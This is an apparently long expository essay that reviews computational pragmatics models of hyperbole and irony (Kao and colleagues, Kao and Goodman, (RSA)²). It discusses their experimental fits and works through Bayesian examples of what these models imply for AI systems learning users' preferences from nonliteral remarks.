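Kao and colleagues explain it by what the speaker wants to convey and how much effort each number takes to say. In their model, the speaker wants to convey the price, her feeling or both, and the price can be either exact or rounded to the nearest ten dollars. This gives six possibilities, two of which are the same because rounding makes no difference to a speaker who only wants to convey her feeling. A buyer who paid 51 dollars and wants to give a rough price could say "50" or "51", but she will usually say "50" because it takes less effort. With the effort values that Kao and colleagues settled on, she would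 do so about 92% of the time. When a listener hears "51", it is therefore more likely that the speaker cares about the exact figure.

The same reasoning is useful when people state preferences as numbers. A traveller who says she would pay 50 euros more for a later flight has probably given a rough figure, and a learner should allow a wider margin of error than if she had said 47.

### What each part contributes

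To find out which parts of the model do the work, Kao and colleagues removed them one at a time. For the remark "The electric kettle cost 1,000 dollars", they varied the questions that the listener considered:

| Questions the listener considers | How it reads "1,000 dollars" |
|---|---|
| The exact price only | As exactly 1,000 |
| The exact or approximate price | As 1,000 or 1,001 |
| The price or the feeling | As a lower, more usual price for a kettle |
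| All of them | As an exaggeration, with some looseness about round numbers, much as people do |

The listener model that considers only the exact price still includes how prices relate to feelings, but it interprets the remark literally because it assumes that the buyer wants to convey only the price. This confirms that adding feelings to the model isn't enough by itself.

When the researchers replaced the measured price priors with a flat one, which makes all ten prices equally likely, the model no longer matched how often people read a price as exaggerated, and it no longer distinguished kettles from laptops. When they made all numbers equally easy to say, the model stopped treating round and sharp numbers differently, although people clearly do. Finally, with a flat prior on feelings, the model no longer predicted that an exaggerated price expresses more annoyance than a literal one.

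Kao and colleagues present these comparisons as charts, without a correlation for each reduced model, so it is hard to say how much each part improves the overall fit. The comparisons do show that the listener needs information about what things cost to recognise that a price is exaggerated, and information about how people feel about prices to work out what the exaggeration expresses. A preference learner could look up what things cost, but how people feel about prices is close to what it is meant to learn.

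### How well the model predicts feelings

Kao and colleagues tested the model's predictions about feelings in a separate experiment with 160 participants. Unlike in the first experiment, participants were told the real price as well as the one the buyer stated. They might read that a kettle cost 50 dollars and that the buyer said it cost 1,000, then rate how likely the buyer was to think it expensive. Many preference learners are in a similar position. A travel assistant usually knows when the flight left and what it cost, and only has to work out how the user feels about it.

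Participants judged the buyer more likely to be annoyed when the buyer exaggerated the price than when the buyer stated the same real price truthfully. The model predicted these ratings less well than it predicted the prices. Over 45 combinations of item, real price and stated price, the correlation was 0.775, compared with 0.968 for price.

Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the participants. When the researchers split the ratings into two halves, the averages of the two halves correlated at only 0.833 on average. Kao and colleagues fairly conclude that the model captures most of the reliable variation in the ratings, but a good deal remains unexplained. If 0.833 is the plain correlation between halves, the standard correction for using only half the data puts the reliability of the full averages at about 0.91. A perfect model could then reach a correlation of about 0.95,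 and this model would account for roughly two thirds of the variation that a perfect one would explain.

The two correlations are not strictly comparable, because the price test covered many more combinations, including many prices that almost nobody would consider. Still, affect is the quantity a preference learner needs to infer, and the evidence for the model is weaker for affect than for price.

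The model also treats a buyer as either annoyed or not, which Kao and colleagues chose for simplicity. A more extreme number can make the listener surer that she is annoyed, but the listener cannot infer how annoyed she is. A preference learner needs that information to make trade-offs, so the model would need a graded scale of feeling and data on how often people with mild and strong dislikes exaggerate.

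The model also assumes that people exaggerate to convey feelings they really have. *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* (2023) distinguishes this honest kind of hyperbole from a dishonest kind, which adds emphasis that the facts need not support. It cites a survey in which English speakers ranked "to clarify" as the main use of hyperbole and "to emphasize" as the second. A customer who calls every small delay a catastrophe to get a faster refund would mislead the model's listener, which would treat her strong words as evidence of annoyance. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues object more broadly that a modeller has to work out people's motives for speaking nonliterally afresh in each setting. Feelings about price are a natural motive to model when people talk about kettles, but people may also exaggerate to be funny or out of habit.

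A more basic limit is that the model fails on sarcasm. Suppose the listener in the two-price example knows that the buyer paid 10,000 dollars for her kettle, and so starts with a 90% probability that she is annoyed. She says sarcastically, "Only 50 dollars." The listener reasons that a contented buyer would be more likely to mention a low price, so it lowers that probability to about 65%. Kao and Goodman later extended the model to irony by separating how strong a feeling is from whether it is positive or negative.

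## Modelling irony: strong feeling or a hidden rhetorical strategy

A hearer who believed the buyer's "10,000 dollars" would be wrong about the price of the kettle but right about her mood. But if someone looks out at the rain and says ironically, "What a lovely day for a picnic", a hearer who believes her is wrong about both the weather and her mood. She could have said "What a horrible day", which the hearer wouldn't have to reverse. A theory of irony therefore has to explain why people say the opposite of what they mean, as well as how hearers recover the meaning.

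Grice explains irony as an open violation of the maxim of truthfulness. Suppose a man whose friend has betrayed a secret to a business rival says "X is a fine friend" to people who know the story. They know that he doesn't believe it, so unless the remark is pointless he must mean something else, most obviously the contradictory. This explains how hearers notice irony, but Grice treated hyperbole and metaphor as open violations of the same maxim, so a hearer cannot tell from the violation alone whether to reverse a statement or tone it down. Kao and Goodman (2015), in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, object that the account also does not explain why it would ever be rational to say the opposite of the truth. And some ironic remarks are true, as in Giora's example of "You sure know a lot", said to someone who is showing off.

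Sperber and Wilson (1981), in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, proposed that an ironist echoes a thought to distance herself from it, rather than asserting what she says. In an example of theirs that Giora quotes, a man predicts a lovely day for a picnic, and his companion can repeat his words happily if the sun shines or scornfully if it rains. The proposal would also explain why most irony uses positive words. People can echo a general hope that things will go well even if nobody has voiced it, but an ironic negative remark needs an earlier one to echo. Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984), in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, tested whether readers need such earlier material to perceive irony, and Giora counts their results as partial support. She also gives the counterexample of someone who walks past a row of Ferraris and says "What a junkyard!", which is ironic but echoes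 nobody.

Clark and Gerrig (1984), in *On the pretense theory of irony*, argued that an ironist pretends to be someone with poor judgement speaking to an uninitiated audience, and expects her real hearers to see through the act. The woman in the rain would be playing a relentless optimist. Garmendia (2018), in *Irony as Pretence*, says the ironist conveys a hostile or derogatory attitude towards the pretence. Sperber (1984), in *Verbal Irony*, replied that pretence might describe parody but fails to cover many kinds of irony, and *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online* (2020) notes that the theory doesn't separate sarcastic pretence from other kinds. Popa-Wyatt (2014) combines pretence and echo in one account.

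This dispute matters for preference learning because it affects whether the literal words of an ironic remark are useful evidence. If irony just means the opposite of what is said, a learner can reverse the literal meaning and then discard it. Giora argues instead that hearers keep both meanings and compare them, and that the literal meaning describes what the speaker would have liked while the comparison shows how far reality fell short. In experiments she describes, the literal meaning was still active in people's minds two seconds after an ironic sentence, but had begun to fade by then after a sincere one. On her view, and often on the echoic view, an ironic "What a lovely day for a picnic" is a fairly direct statement that the speaker wanted good weather.

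### Adding the strength of a feeling

Kao and Goodman tried to derive irony from the principles that had worked for hyperbole, without building in echo or pretence. They kept the equations of the price model and changed only how it represented feeling. In the price model, the buyer was either annoyed or not. For the weather, they first described the speaker's feeling by its valence, which is positive or negative, and then added arousal, which is high or low. Anger, for example, has negative valence and high arousal, while contentment has positive valence and low arousal. The speaker may want to convey the state of the weather, her valence or her arousal, and the listener doesn't know which.

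Kao and Goodman simulated a listener who hears "The weather is terrible" when the possible states are terrible, bad, neutral, good and amazing. With valence alone, the model produced hyperbole but not irony. If the weather looked bad, the listener concluded that it was merely bad. If it looked amazing, the listener still took the remark literally, because a pleased speaker would have had no reason to choose a word that suggests displeasure. When arousal was added, the listener in amazing weather concluded that the weather was amazing. Terrible and amazing weather both provoke strong feelings, so "terrible" conveys a strong feeling well even if it misleads about whether that feeling is positive or negative.

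A smaller example with invented numbers shows the change. Suppose the weather is terrible, OK or amazing, and the speaker can use any of these three words. She feels positive with probability 0.02 in terrible weather, 0.5 in OK weather and 0.98 in amazing weather. Her feeling is strong with probability 0.9 in terrible or amazing weather, and 0.1 in OK weather. The questions the listener considers are equally likely, and α is 1. The listener can see that the weather is probably amazing, and then hears "The weather is terrible."

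| Weather | Before the remark | After it, with valence only | After it, with valence and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazing | 75% | 11.6% | 63.8% |
| OK | 20% | 39.6% | 17.1% |
| Terrible | 5% | 48.7% | 19.1% |

A speaker who wants to convey that she is pleased says "terrible" only about 1% of the time, because a literal listener would almost certainly conclude that she was displeased. If she instead wants to convey that her feeling is strong, she says "terrible" 47% of the time, "amazing" 47% and "OK" 5%. Once the listener allows for this second aim, it can reconcile the word "terrible" with the sunshine outside.

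The listener uses the speaker's words as well as what it can see. If the speaker says "The weather is OK", the same listener assigns the highest probability, 53%, to OK weather. Kao and Goodman found the same in their simulation, where the listener inferred neutral weather when the speaker said "ok" in amazing weather.

In this example, with arousal in the model, the ironic remark lowers the probability that the speaker is pleased from 84% to 64%. "Terrible" is still evidence that she is displeased, and the listener concludes that she is pleased only because it began with a strong belief that people enjoy this kind of weather. The remark also raises the probability that her feeling is strong from 74% to 83%.

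The model also doesn't fully explain why people speak ironically. A speaker who loves the weather could say "amazing", which conveys the strength of her feeling as well as "terrible" does, and also correctly conveys what the weather is like and that her feeling is positive. In this example, "terrible" is never better than "amazing", and is equally good only when she cares only about conveying strength. "Terrible" would have an advantage only if terrible weather provoked strong feelings more reliably than amazing weather does. The example also treats ironic praise and ironic complaint alike, although people rarely use negative words to praise.

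### Nine views from a window

Kao and Goodman chose the weather for their experiments because they could show it in pictures, without words that might influence the answers. They used nine photographs: three of sunshine, three of cloud, and three of rain or snow. They recruited native English speakers in the United States through Mechanical Turk.

In the first experiment, 49 people supplied the priors. They read that someone, say Ann, looks out of the window and sees the view in the picture. They chose how Ann would rate the weather, from terrible to amazing, and used sliders to rate how likely she was to feel excited, happy, content, neutral, sad, disgusted and angry. The researchers used the weather ratings to get P(s) for each picture.

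The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the few underlying scales along which ratings vary most, to reduce seven emotions to two dimensions. The first scale corresponded to valence and accounted for 69% of the variation, and the second corresponded to arousal and accounted for 14%. They converted positions on each scale into probabilities and averaged them for each weather rating to get the probability of positive valence and of high arousal for each weather state.

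In the second experiment, a further 59 people saw the same pictures and read that Ann, looking out of the window with a friend, says "The weather is ...", followed by "terrible", "bad", "ok", "good" or "amazing". They rated how ironic she was being, how she would really rate the weather and how likely she was to feel each emotion. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave "The weather is terrible" an average irony rating of 0.90 for one sunny picture and 0.15 for one bad-weather picture. They thought that Ann most likely found the weather amazing in the sunny picture and bad in the other, where they read "terrible" as hyperbole.

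The researchers then chose the model's remaining values to match these answers as closely as possible. The best fit had an α of 1 and probabilities of 0.3 that Ann wanted to convey the weather, 0.3 her valence and 0.4 her arousal. They compared the full model with three simpler ones. The literal model takes every remark at face value, and the prior-only model ignores the remark and goes by the picture. These are the correlations with people's answers:

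| Model | Weather | Valence | Arousal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Prior only | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Valence only | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Valence and arousal | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The full model performs best on every measure, and its advantage is clearest for valence. The valence-only model, which reasons about the speaker but cannot recognise irony, predicts valence less well than the prior-only model, which uses the picture but not what Ann says. Most of the full model's success still depends on the picture, since the view from the window alone gives correlations of 0.79 for the weather and 0.84 for valence.

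The model recovers the sign of the feeling much better than its strength, which a preference learner needs for trade-offs. Part of the difference arises because participants agreed less about arousal than about valence. The noise ceiling measures this agreement, as the split-half figure did for the price model, but it is not a strict maximum, since the model's 0.96 for valence exceeds it. By the same reasoning as before, a perfect model could reach correlations of about 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The model then accounts for about 97% of the variation in valence that a perfect model would explain, but only about 57% for arousal.

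The model can also identify irony without any instruction to look for it. Kao and Goodman measured the gap between the valence the model inferred and the valence of the literal words, and this gap correlated at 0.86 with people's irony ratings. A learner could measure the same gap and ask the user what she meant when it is large.

Kao and Goodman acknowledge that their model leaves out what the echoic and pretence theories describe. It has no memory of earlier remarks. If Ann's friend had promised sunshine that morning and it was now pouring, a person would more easily recognise "The weather is amazing" as irony, but the model's listener would interpret it the same way with or without the promise. An assistant that keeps a record of the conversation could check whether a user is repeating its words, but it would need a different model to use that information.

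### Irony as a hidden strategy

Both models discussed so far explain nonliteral speech by the feelings a speaker wants to convey. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues object to modelling speakers' motives anew for each setting. In their example, a teacher says of a pupil with poor exam results, "This one is really sharp." A listener can understand the teacher without knowing whether he is frustrated or joking.

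Their model, (RSA)², stands for Rhetorical-Strategy-Aware RSA. It leaves out the motive and asks only which rhetorical strategy the speaker is using, which means how she intends her words to be taken: literally, ironically, as hyperbole or as understatement. Each strategy r has a rhetorical function f_r(c, s, u). This is a number between 0 and 1 for how well the words u can convey the state s in the context c under that strategy. It replaces the true-or-false value of the basic model, and the rest follows the usual steps:

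L0(s | u, c, r) ∝ f_r(c, s, u) × P(s | c)

S1(u | s, c, r) ∝ L0(s | u, c, r)^α × P(u | c)

L1(s | u, c, r) ∝ S1(u | s, c, r) × P(s | c)

The factor P(u | c) is the probability of saying u in that context before the speaker considers its meaning, and it does the work of the earlier cost term. The listener doesn't know the strategy, so it calculates an interpretation for each one and averages them, weighted by how likely each strategy is:

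L1(s | u, c) = Σ L1(s | u, c, r) × P(r | u, c)

where the sum runs over the strategies.

In the paper's running example, someone says "The weather is amazing" during a blizzard. Under the literal strategy, the words can only mean that the weather is amazing. Under irony, the rhetorical function is 1 for terrible weather and 0 for amazing weather. Under hyperbole, it is 1 for good weather and 0 for amazing weather. Suppose each strategy allows only one state, and the listener considers irony 80% likely, a literal meaning 15% and hyperbole 5%. The listener then assigns a probability of 80% to terrible weather, 15% to amazing weather and 5% to good weather.

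These results are the same as the strategy probabilities. The blizzard can affect the listener's conclusion only by changing those probabilities, because under the literal strategy the listener concludes that the weather is amazing however hard it is snowing. When a strategy allows several states, as hyperbole does with prices, knowledge of the context also helps the listener choose among them.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues prove that the affect-based models are a special case of theirs. The trick is to treat each question under discussion as if it were a strategy. Let s include the speaker's feeling as well as the facts, and for each question q set

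f_q(c, s, u) = L0(q(s) | u, c) / (k × P(s | c))

Here L0(q(s) | u, c) is the total probability that the ordinary literal listener assigns to all states with the same answer to q as s, and k is a constant that keeps the function at or below 1. When the first equation of (RSA)² multiplies this function by P(s | c), the prior cancels and leaves the literal listener of the affect-based model. The speaker and the pragmatic listener then match as well. The proof requires every state to have a prior probability above zero.

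The reverse is not true, because a question in the affect-based models can only sort states into groups. For a given prior, the literal listener can therefore reach only a finite number of conclusions. A rhetorical function can take any value between 0 and 1, which allows conclusions beyond these.

The proof applies once the strategy is fixed and does not cover the final averaging over strategies. Kao and Goodman's listener starts with a prior over questions and infers from the words which question the speaker was probably answering. The (RSA)² listener is instead given the probability of each strategy. To guarantee the same interpretation, those probabilities would have to be the ones Kao and Goodman's listener would have inferred.

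### Fit to the price and weather data

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested (RSA)² on the data from both earlier studies. They measured the average gap between the model's probabilities and people's, so lower numbers are better:

| Listener | Prices | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Affect-based, literal | not reported | 0.2377 |
| Affect-based, pragmatic | 0.0436 | 0.1278 |
| (RSA)², literal | 0.0438 | 0.1647 |
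| (RSA)², pragmatic | 0.0467 | 0.1229 |

For prices, the researchers wrote the rhetorical functions by hand. Hyperbole allows any price more than ten dollars below the stated one, and understatement allows any price more than ten dollars above it. A third strategy covers round numbers and allows a difference of one dollar, and the literal strategy allows only the stated price. Each function gives all other prices a value of 0.001. A listener who hears that a kettle cost 10,000 dollars can use the hyperbole strategy to consider all the lower prices and then favour those that are usual for kettles.

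The researchers gave each of the four strategies a probability of one quarter, whatever the speaker said, and they attribute the model's slightly worse fit to this. If a buyer says that her kettle cost 51 dollars, she probably means it, but the listener still treats understatement as just as likely as the literal truth, and so gives too much probability to high prices. The other two strategies don't fit the remark at all, because no price in the experiment was low enough for "51" to be an exaggeration, and 51 is not a round number. Under those strategies, the literal listener keeps its prior. The model does surprisingly well given such crude assumptions.

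(RSA)² fits the weather data slightly better than the affect-based model, but it had two advantages. The researchers trained a small neural network, with more than 300 adjustable numbers, to learn the rhetorical functions from part of people's interpretations, rather than writing the functions by hand. They also took the probability of irony for each remark from the participants' irony ratings. Kao and Goodman fitted three numbers to the interpretations, and their model had to infer when Ann was being ironic. An improvement from 0.1278 to 0.1229 is small given these advantages. It shows that a hidden strategy can describe people's interpretations, but it is weak evidence that people reason this way.

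### What the listener no longer learns

(RSA)² does not model the speaker's motive, so it also leaves out the speaker's feeling. In the earlier example with two prices, hearing "10,000 dollars" raised the affect-based listener's probability that the buyer was annoyed from 20% to about 65%. An (RSA)² listener that chose the hyperbole strategy would also infer a price of 50 dollars. But if it then looked up how often that price annoys people, it would find the same 20% as before, so it would learn nothing about the buyer from the exaggeration.

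This problem doesn't show up in the weather data because words like "terrible" and "amazing" are already judgements. A listener who works out how Ann would really rate the weather has mostly worked out how she feels about it. An assistant that hears "Five in the morning. Lovely" can't infer the speaker's feelings this way, because the fact in question is only a departure time.

One could make (RSA)² infer feelings by letting s stand for the user's feeling or reward weight instead of a fact. The rhetorical functions would then have to specify which degrees of dislike a sarcastic "lovely" can express, and someone would have to write or learn these functions for each kind of remark. The affect-based models derive this from data on how people feel about prices or weather. (RSA)² lets the modeller leave out speakers' motives, but learning preferences would require adding much of that information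 back.

### Short stories and language models

The hidden-strategy model is most useful where nobody has measured people's feelings in advance. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues therefore also tried it on short stories about everyday life, using language models to supply the probabilities. They did not include an affect-based model in this test because they would have had to define a suitable set of feelings for every story.

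They expanded an existing collection, PragMega, into PragMega+, which contains 50 stories that end in an ironic remark, each with a sincere version in which the same remark is true. In one pair, a father comes home and says "I love how clean your room is," but his children have tidied up only in the sincere version. The model chooses among four meanings: the literal one, the ironic one, one that only shares a word with the remark, and an unrelated one. The test set had 25 ironic and 25 sincere stories.

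The researchers used two small language models, one from Mistral and one from Meta. For each story, one model generated 50 other remarks the speaker might have made. The other answered multiple-choice questions about what the speaker meant, whether the speaker was sincere, and what the speaker would mean if the remark were sincere or if it were not. The researchers used its confidence in each option as a probability.

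Without any strategies, the language model gave the correct meaning an average probability of 0.48 in the ironic stories and 0.95 in the sincere ones. With strategies, every version gave it more than 0.8 in the ironic stories, but the best version overall gave it only 0.77 in the sincere ones. Across both kinds of story, that version raised the average probability of the correct meaning from 0.73 to 0.85.

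That average assumes that half of all remarks are ironic. If the share is smaller, the loss on sincere remarks soon outweighs the gain on ironic ones. Even if the strategies had made the model certain of the correct meaning in every ironic story, which they didn't, it would gain 0.52 on each ironic remark and lose 0.18 on each sincere one. To break even, at least a quarter of all remarks would have to be ironic, and Gibbs's figure for talk among friends was only 8%.

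Most of the improvement seems to come from asking about sincerity rather than from reasoning about speakers, since the best version used only the literal listener, which skips that reasoning. When the researchers made all four meanings equally likely before the remark, the pragmatic listeners' average probability for the correct meaning fell from 0.76–0.84 to 0.44–0.51. They conclude that most of what the pragmatic listener added came from the language model's knowledge of what a speaker in that situation would want to convey. Part of the problem was that most of the alternative remarks were literal statements of the intended meaning, such as "Her scores were well below average", which gave the listener little to compare the ironic remark with.

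### Where the strategy probabilities come from

In all three tests, the (RSA)² listener took the probability of each strategy from outside the model. It used a fixed quarter for prices, participants' irony ratings for the weather, and a language model's answers for the stories. The listener's conclusions depend heavily on these probabilities. In the stories, the language model gave irony an average probability of 0.88 when the speaker was ironic, but it gave sincerity only 0.55 when the speaker was sincere, which left an average probability of 0.45 that a sincere speaker was being ironic. The best version reduced the effect of this error by using only the likelier strategy in each story instead of averaging the two.

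Correcting for how rare irony is would help the listener with sincere remarks but hurt it with ironic ones. Suppose the language model answers as though half of all remarks were ironic, and the true share is 8%. By Bayes' rule, an irony probability of 0.45 for a sincere remark would fall to about 0.07. But a probability of 0.88 for an ironic remark would fall to about 0.39, so the listener would then take the ironic remark literally. To do well on both kinds of remark, the listener needs better evidence about which ones are ironic.

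A listener could calculate the strategy probabilities from the situation instead. In the blizzard example, suppose that one remark in ten about the weather is ironic, and that the listener gives a probability of 0.9 to the speaker finding the weather terrible and 0.01 to her finding it amazing. Suppose also that she says "amazing" only when she is sincere about amazing weather or ironic about terrible weather. Sincerity then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and irony has a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the probability of irony is about 91%. This calculation needs no irony ratings, but it requires knowing how the speaker would judge a blizzard.

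The modeller also has to list the strategies in advance. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tried to discover them automatically by grouping alternative remarks with similar wording and treating each group as a strategy. The best version gave the correct meaning a probability of 0.66 overall and only 0.41 in the sincere stories.

The researchers' question to the language model shows how such a system can build in assumptions about the preferences it is meant to learn. They asked whether the speaker was "sincere" because the word "irony" gave worse results, and they defined a sincere remark as one that fits the situation. According to their instructions, someone who calls the weather amazing when it is raining is not being sincere. That is a reasonable guess about most people, but if a user who loves rain said it and meant it, a language model that followed these instructions would classify her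 remark as insincere, and the listener would conclude that she dislikes rain.

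## Reading irony when the speaker's preference is the unknown

Every model described so far would have similar trouble with the user who loves rain. These models all recognise speech as nonliteral when its literal meaning conflicts with something the listener already believes, such as that kettles rarely cost 10,000 dollars or that hardly anyone enjoys a blizzard. A preference learner has to infer what one particular person likes, but it would already need that information to tell whether she means what she says.

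We can rerun the kettle example with everything else the same, but with a listener who lacks this kind of knowledge and gives each price a probability of 0.5, instead of 0.999 for 50 dollars and 0.001 for 10,000.

| State | Prior probability | Chance of "10,000", averaged over the two questions | Probability after hearing "10,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid 50, annoyed | 0.10 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Paid 50, not annoyed | 0.40 | 0.06 | 4.4% |
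| Paid 10,000, annoyed | 0.45 | 0.91 | 81.8% |
| Paid 10,000, not annoyed | 0.05 | 0.56 | 5.6% |

The listener now gives the literal price a probability of about 87%, up from less than 1%, and puts the probability that the buyer is annoyed at 90%, as a literal listener would. It still allows for speakers who only want to convey a feeling, but no longer has reason to think this buyer is one of them. Kao and colleagues saw the same loss when they gave their full model a flat price prior.

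The ironic reading disappears in the same way. In the small weather example, a listener who can see the sunshine gives amazing weather a probability of 64% even after hearing "The weather is terrible." If the curtains are drawn and all three kinds of weather are equally likely, the same model gives terrible weather 69% and amazing weather 15%. Its probability that the speaker is pleased falls from 50% to 18%.

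Software can look up the price of a kettle or the weather forecast, but it has no such source for whether a particular user likes leaving at five in the morning.

### Sincere people with unusual tastes

Suppose that a traveller either likes or dislikes such flights and says either "I love it" or "I hate it". Write q for the liking rate, the proportion of people who like these flights, and r for the reversal rate, the probability that a speaker says the opposite of what she feels. By Bayes' rule,

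P(likes it | "I love it") = q(1 − r) / (q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r)

Let r be 10%. If half of all travellers like early flights, there is a 90% probability that someone who says "I love it" likes them. If only 2% do, the probability is about 16%. The speaker's words and habits are the same in both cases, but the lower share of travellers who like early flights changes the learner's interpretation from sincere to ironic.

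Here is what a thousand travellers would say if 2% of them liked early flights:

| | Say "I love it" | Say "I hate it" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 who like early flights | 18 | 2 |
| 980 who dislike them | 98 | 882 |

Of the 116 people who say "I love it", 98 are being ironic, so a learner that knows nothing else about them should assign each a 16% probability of being sincere. But if it acts on the likelier reading, it will treat all 18 sincere speakers as ironic. It will also take literally the two people who say "I hate it" ironically. It is therefore right about 980 people but wrong about all 20 who like early flights.

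A learner that took everyone literally would be right about only 900 people, but those would include 18 of the 20 enthusiasts. Overall accuracy would favour the first learner, by 98% to 90%, even though it could have scored 98% by ignoring what travellers say and assuming that they all dislike early flights.

Under the formula, the learner's probability that the speaker likes early flights exceeds one half only if q is greater than r, meaning that people with that taste are more common than reversed remarks. People rarely use negative words to praise, but this makes little difference. If the enthusiasts never spoke ironically and only the others did, the 16% would rise to 17%.

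The rule affects more than 2% of people, because someone with ordinary tastes in most things may still have an unusual one. If a learner dealt with fifty independent matters, and 2% of people held the unusual view on each, about 64% of users would hold at least one unusual view.

A flat prior would protect these people, but the learner would no longer recognise irony. With q set to one half, it would be 90% sure that each person who said "I love it" meant it, including the 98 who meant the opposite. In this example, it would reach the same conclusions as the literal learner.

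### Saying it again

A sincere enthusiast might repeat the remark. If the speaker decides independently each time whether to be ironic, each "I love it" multiplies the odds that she likes early flights by 0.9/0.1, or nine. Starting from a prior of 2%, the probability rises to 16% after the first remark, 62% after the second and 94% after the third.

But people don't choose their tone independently for each sentence. A traveller who finds early flights absurd may keep joking that she adores them. If each speaker is either sincere or ironic about the topic throughout, the learner gains no new information when she repeats herself, and the probability stays at 16%.

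Even a few such people limit how much a learner can gain from hearing a remark repeated. Suppose only one traveller in a hundred is always ironic about early flights, and everyone else is always sincere. Of ten thousand travellers, 198 would sincerely say they loved early flights and 98 would keep saying so ironically. A learner that heard any of them say it a thousand times could be only 67% sure that the speaker meant it. The regression described earlier would do worse, because its confidence grows with every remark.

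### Why words alone cannot settle it

So far the learner has known both q and r. If it has to estimate them from what people say, it faces a deeper problem. The overall probability of hearing "I love it" is

P("I love it") = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r

If we replace q with 1 − q and r with 1 − r, the first term becomes (1 − q)r and the second becomes q(1 − r), so the sum is unchanged.

The same holds for any series of remarks. If a speaker makes n remarks, of which k are "I love it", and decides each time whether to reverse her meaning, the probability of hearing that series is

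q(1 − r)^k × r^(n − k) + (1 − q)r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k)

The substitution again swaps the two terms and leaves the sum unchanged. If she is sincere throughout or ironic throughout, the first formula already applies.

If 2% of people like early flights and speakers reverse 10% of their remarks, people say "I love it" 11.6% of the time. The rate is the same if 98% like early flights and speakers reverse 90% of their remarks. But someone who says "I love it" has a 16% probability of liking early flights in the first population and an 84% probability in the second. A learner that heard several remarks from each of many people could infer that there were two kinds of speaker, one that usually says "I love it" and one that usually says "I hate it", and how common each was. It could not tell from speech alone whether the people who usually say "I love it" like early flights or are being ironic.

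The argument also covers reward weights and richer language. Any rule for how people choose their words has a mirrored version, in which people with weight w say what people with weight −w say under the original rule. Mirroring both the rule and the prior leaves the probability of every possible conversation unchanged.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found this symmetry in the more general problem of inferring what people want from how they behave. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says how good each action is for her in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. For every planner they define a negative, which does with R what the original would do with its opposite:

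(−p)(R) = p(−R)

If a planner p and a reward function R together produce the observed behaviour, so do −p and −R, because the minus signs cancel. Someone who pursues her goals competently therefore behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goals and always acts against them. A speaker who is always ironic is a milder case, because she reverses only what she says.

In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he has been playing confidently, and she calls instead of folding. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he will probably win. In this hand, the two goals are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

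When two explanations fit the evidence equally well, people often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and show that preferring simplicity doesn't help here. A program for −p and −R is barely longer than one for p and R. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as a planner that ignores the reward function and so behaves the same way whatever the person wants. In the flight example, this would be a traveller who says "I love it" however she feels. These results hold for programming languages in which operations like changing a sign are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible account of a person is more complicated than the useless ones, and support this with informal arguments about how intricate human biases are.

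More observation wouldn't help either, since Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. They conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which it cannot derive from observation alone. Because people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share such assumptions.

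In the flight example, we can rule out the second population by assuming only that r is below one half, meaning that people say what they feel more often than they say the reverse. Few people would dispute this assumption, and Gibbs's count of ironic turns among friends fits it easily. But a learner that starts with no assumptions can't use such a count to prove it, because somebody first has to decide which remarks were ironic. Asking the speakers doesn't avoid the problem, since "I was being sarcastic" is another remark that a constant ironist might reverse.

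In practice, one modest assumption removes the symmetry. But it doesn't help the learner believe the 18 sincere enthusiasts, because the calculation that overrode them already set r at 10%. Even if most remarks are sincere, most people who say "I love it" about a five o'clock flight may not be. To tell which of them are, a learner needs evidence about the individual speaker.

### Circumstances and population data

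People can recognize irony without already knowing the speaker's preference because they hear the tone of voice, know the speaker, see what is going on and have a good idea of what most people like. A learner could use the same evidence instead of relying on the words alone.

Visible circumstances help less than they seem to. In Kao and Goodman's experiments, participants could use the picture of the view from the window to infer how Ann probably felt only because they knew how people usually feel about sunshine and snow. Similarly, an assistant that knows the flight leaves at five in the morning can infer this user's feelings only from what most travellers think of such flights, which again means relying on the 2%.

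Population data therefore improve the learner's average accuracy but also cause its mistakes about unusual people. Finer data may help. If the learner knows that the user regularly gets up at four, and 30% of people who do so like early flights, the probability that her "I love it" is sincere rises from 16% to 79%. But the learner would still make mistakes about people who are unusual for their group.

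Circumstances are more useful when they conflict with something the user has asked for. If she requested a departure after nine and the assistant booked one at five, "lovely" conflicts with her request, and the learner can suspect irony without assuming anything about travellers in general. Requests are also likely to be more reliable than comments, because someone who ironically asks for an early flight may have one booked for them. Suppose that people ask for the opposite of what they want in only one request in 200. A request for an early flight would then raise the probability that the user likes early flights from 2% to 80%, and a later "I love it" would raise it to 97%. The actual gain would be smaller, since people also request early flights because they are cheap or because they have a meeting at ten.

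Choices have the same weakness as requests, and the argument against inferring preferences from requests applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in practice one could tell what Alice wanted by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards, but they point out that this inference already relies on many normative assumptions. Still, assuming that people tend to choose what they like is different from assuming that they say what they mean, so a learner that uses both assumptions can check one against the other.

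### Tone

Tone could in principle provide evidence that doesn't depend on what most people like. An ironist may drawl or wink, which would identify many of the 98 ironists. For the 18 sincere enthusiasts, the only evidence from tone is the absence of such signs, which is weaker because ironists don't always give them.

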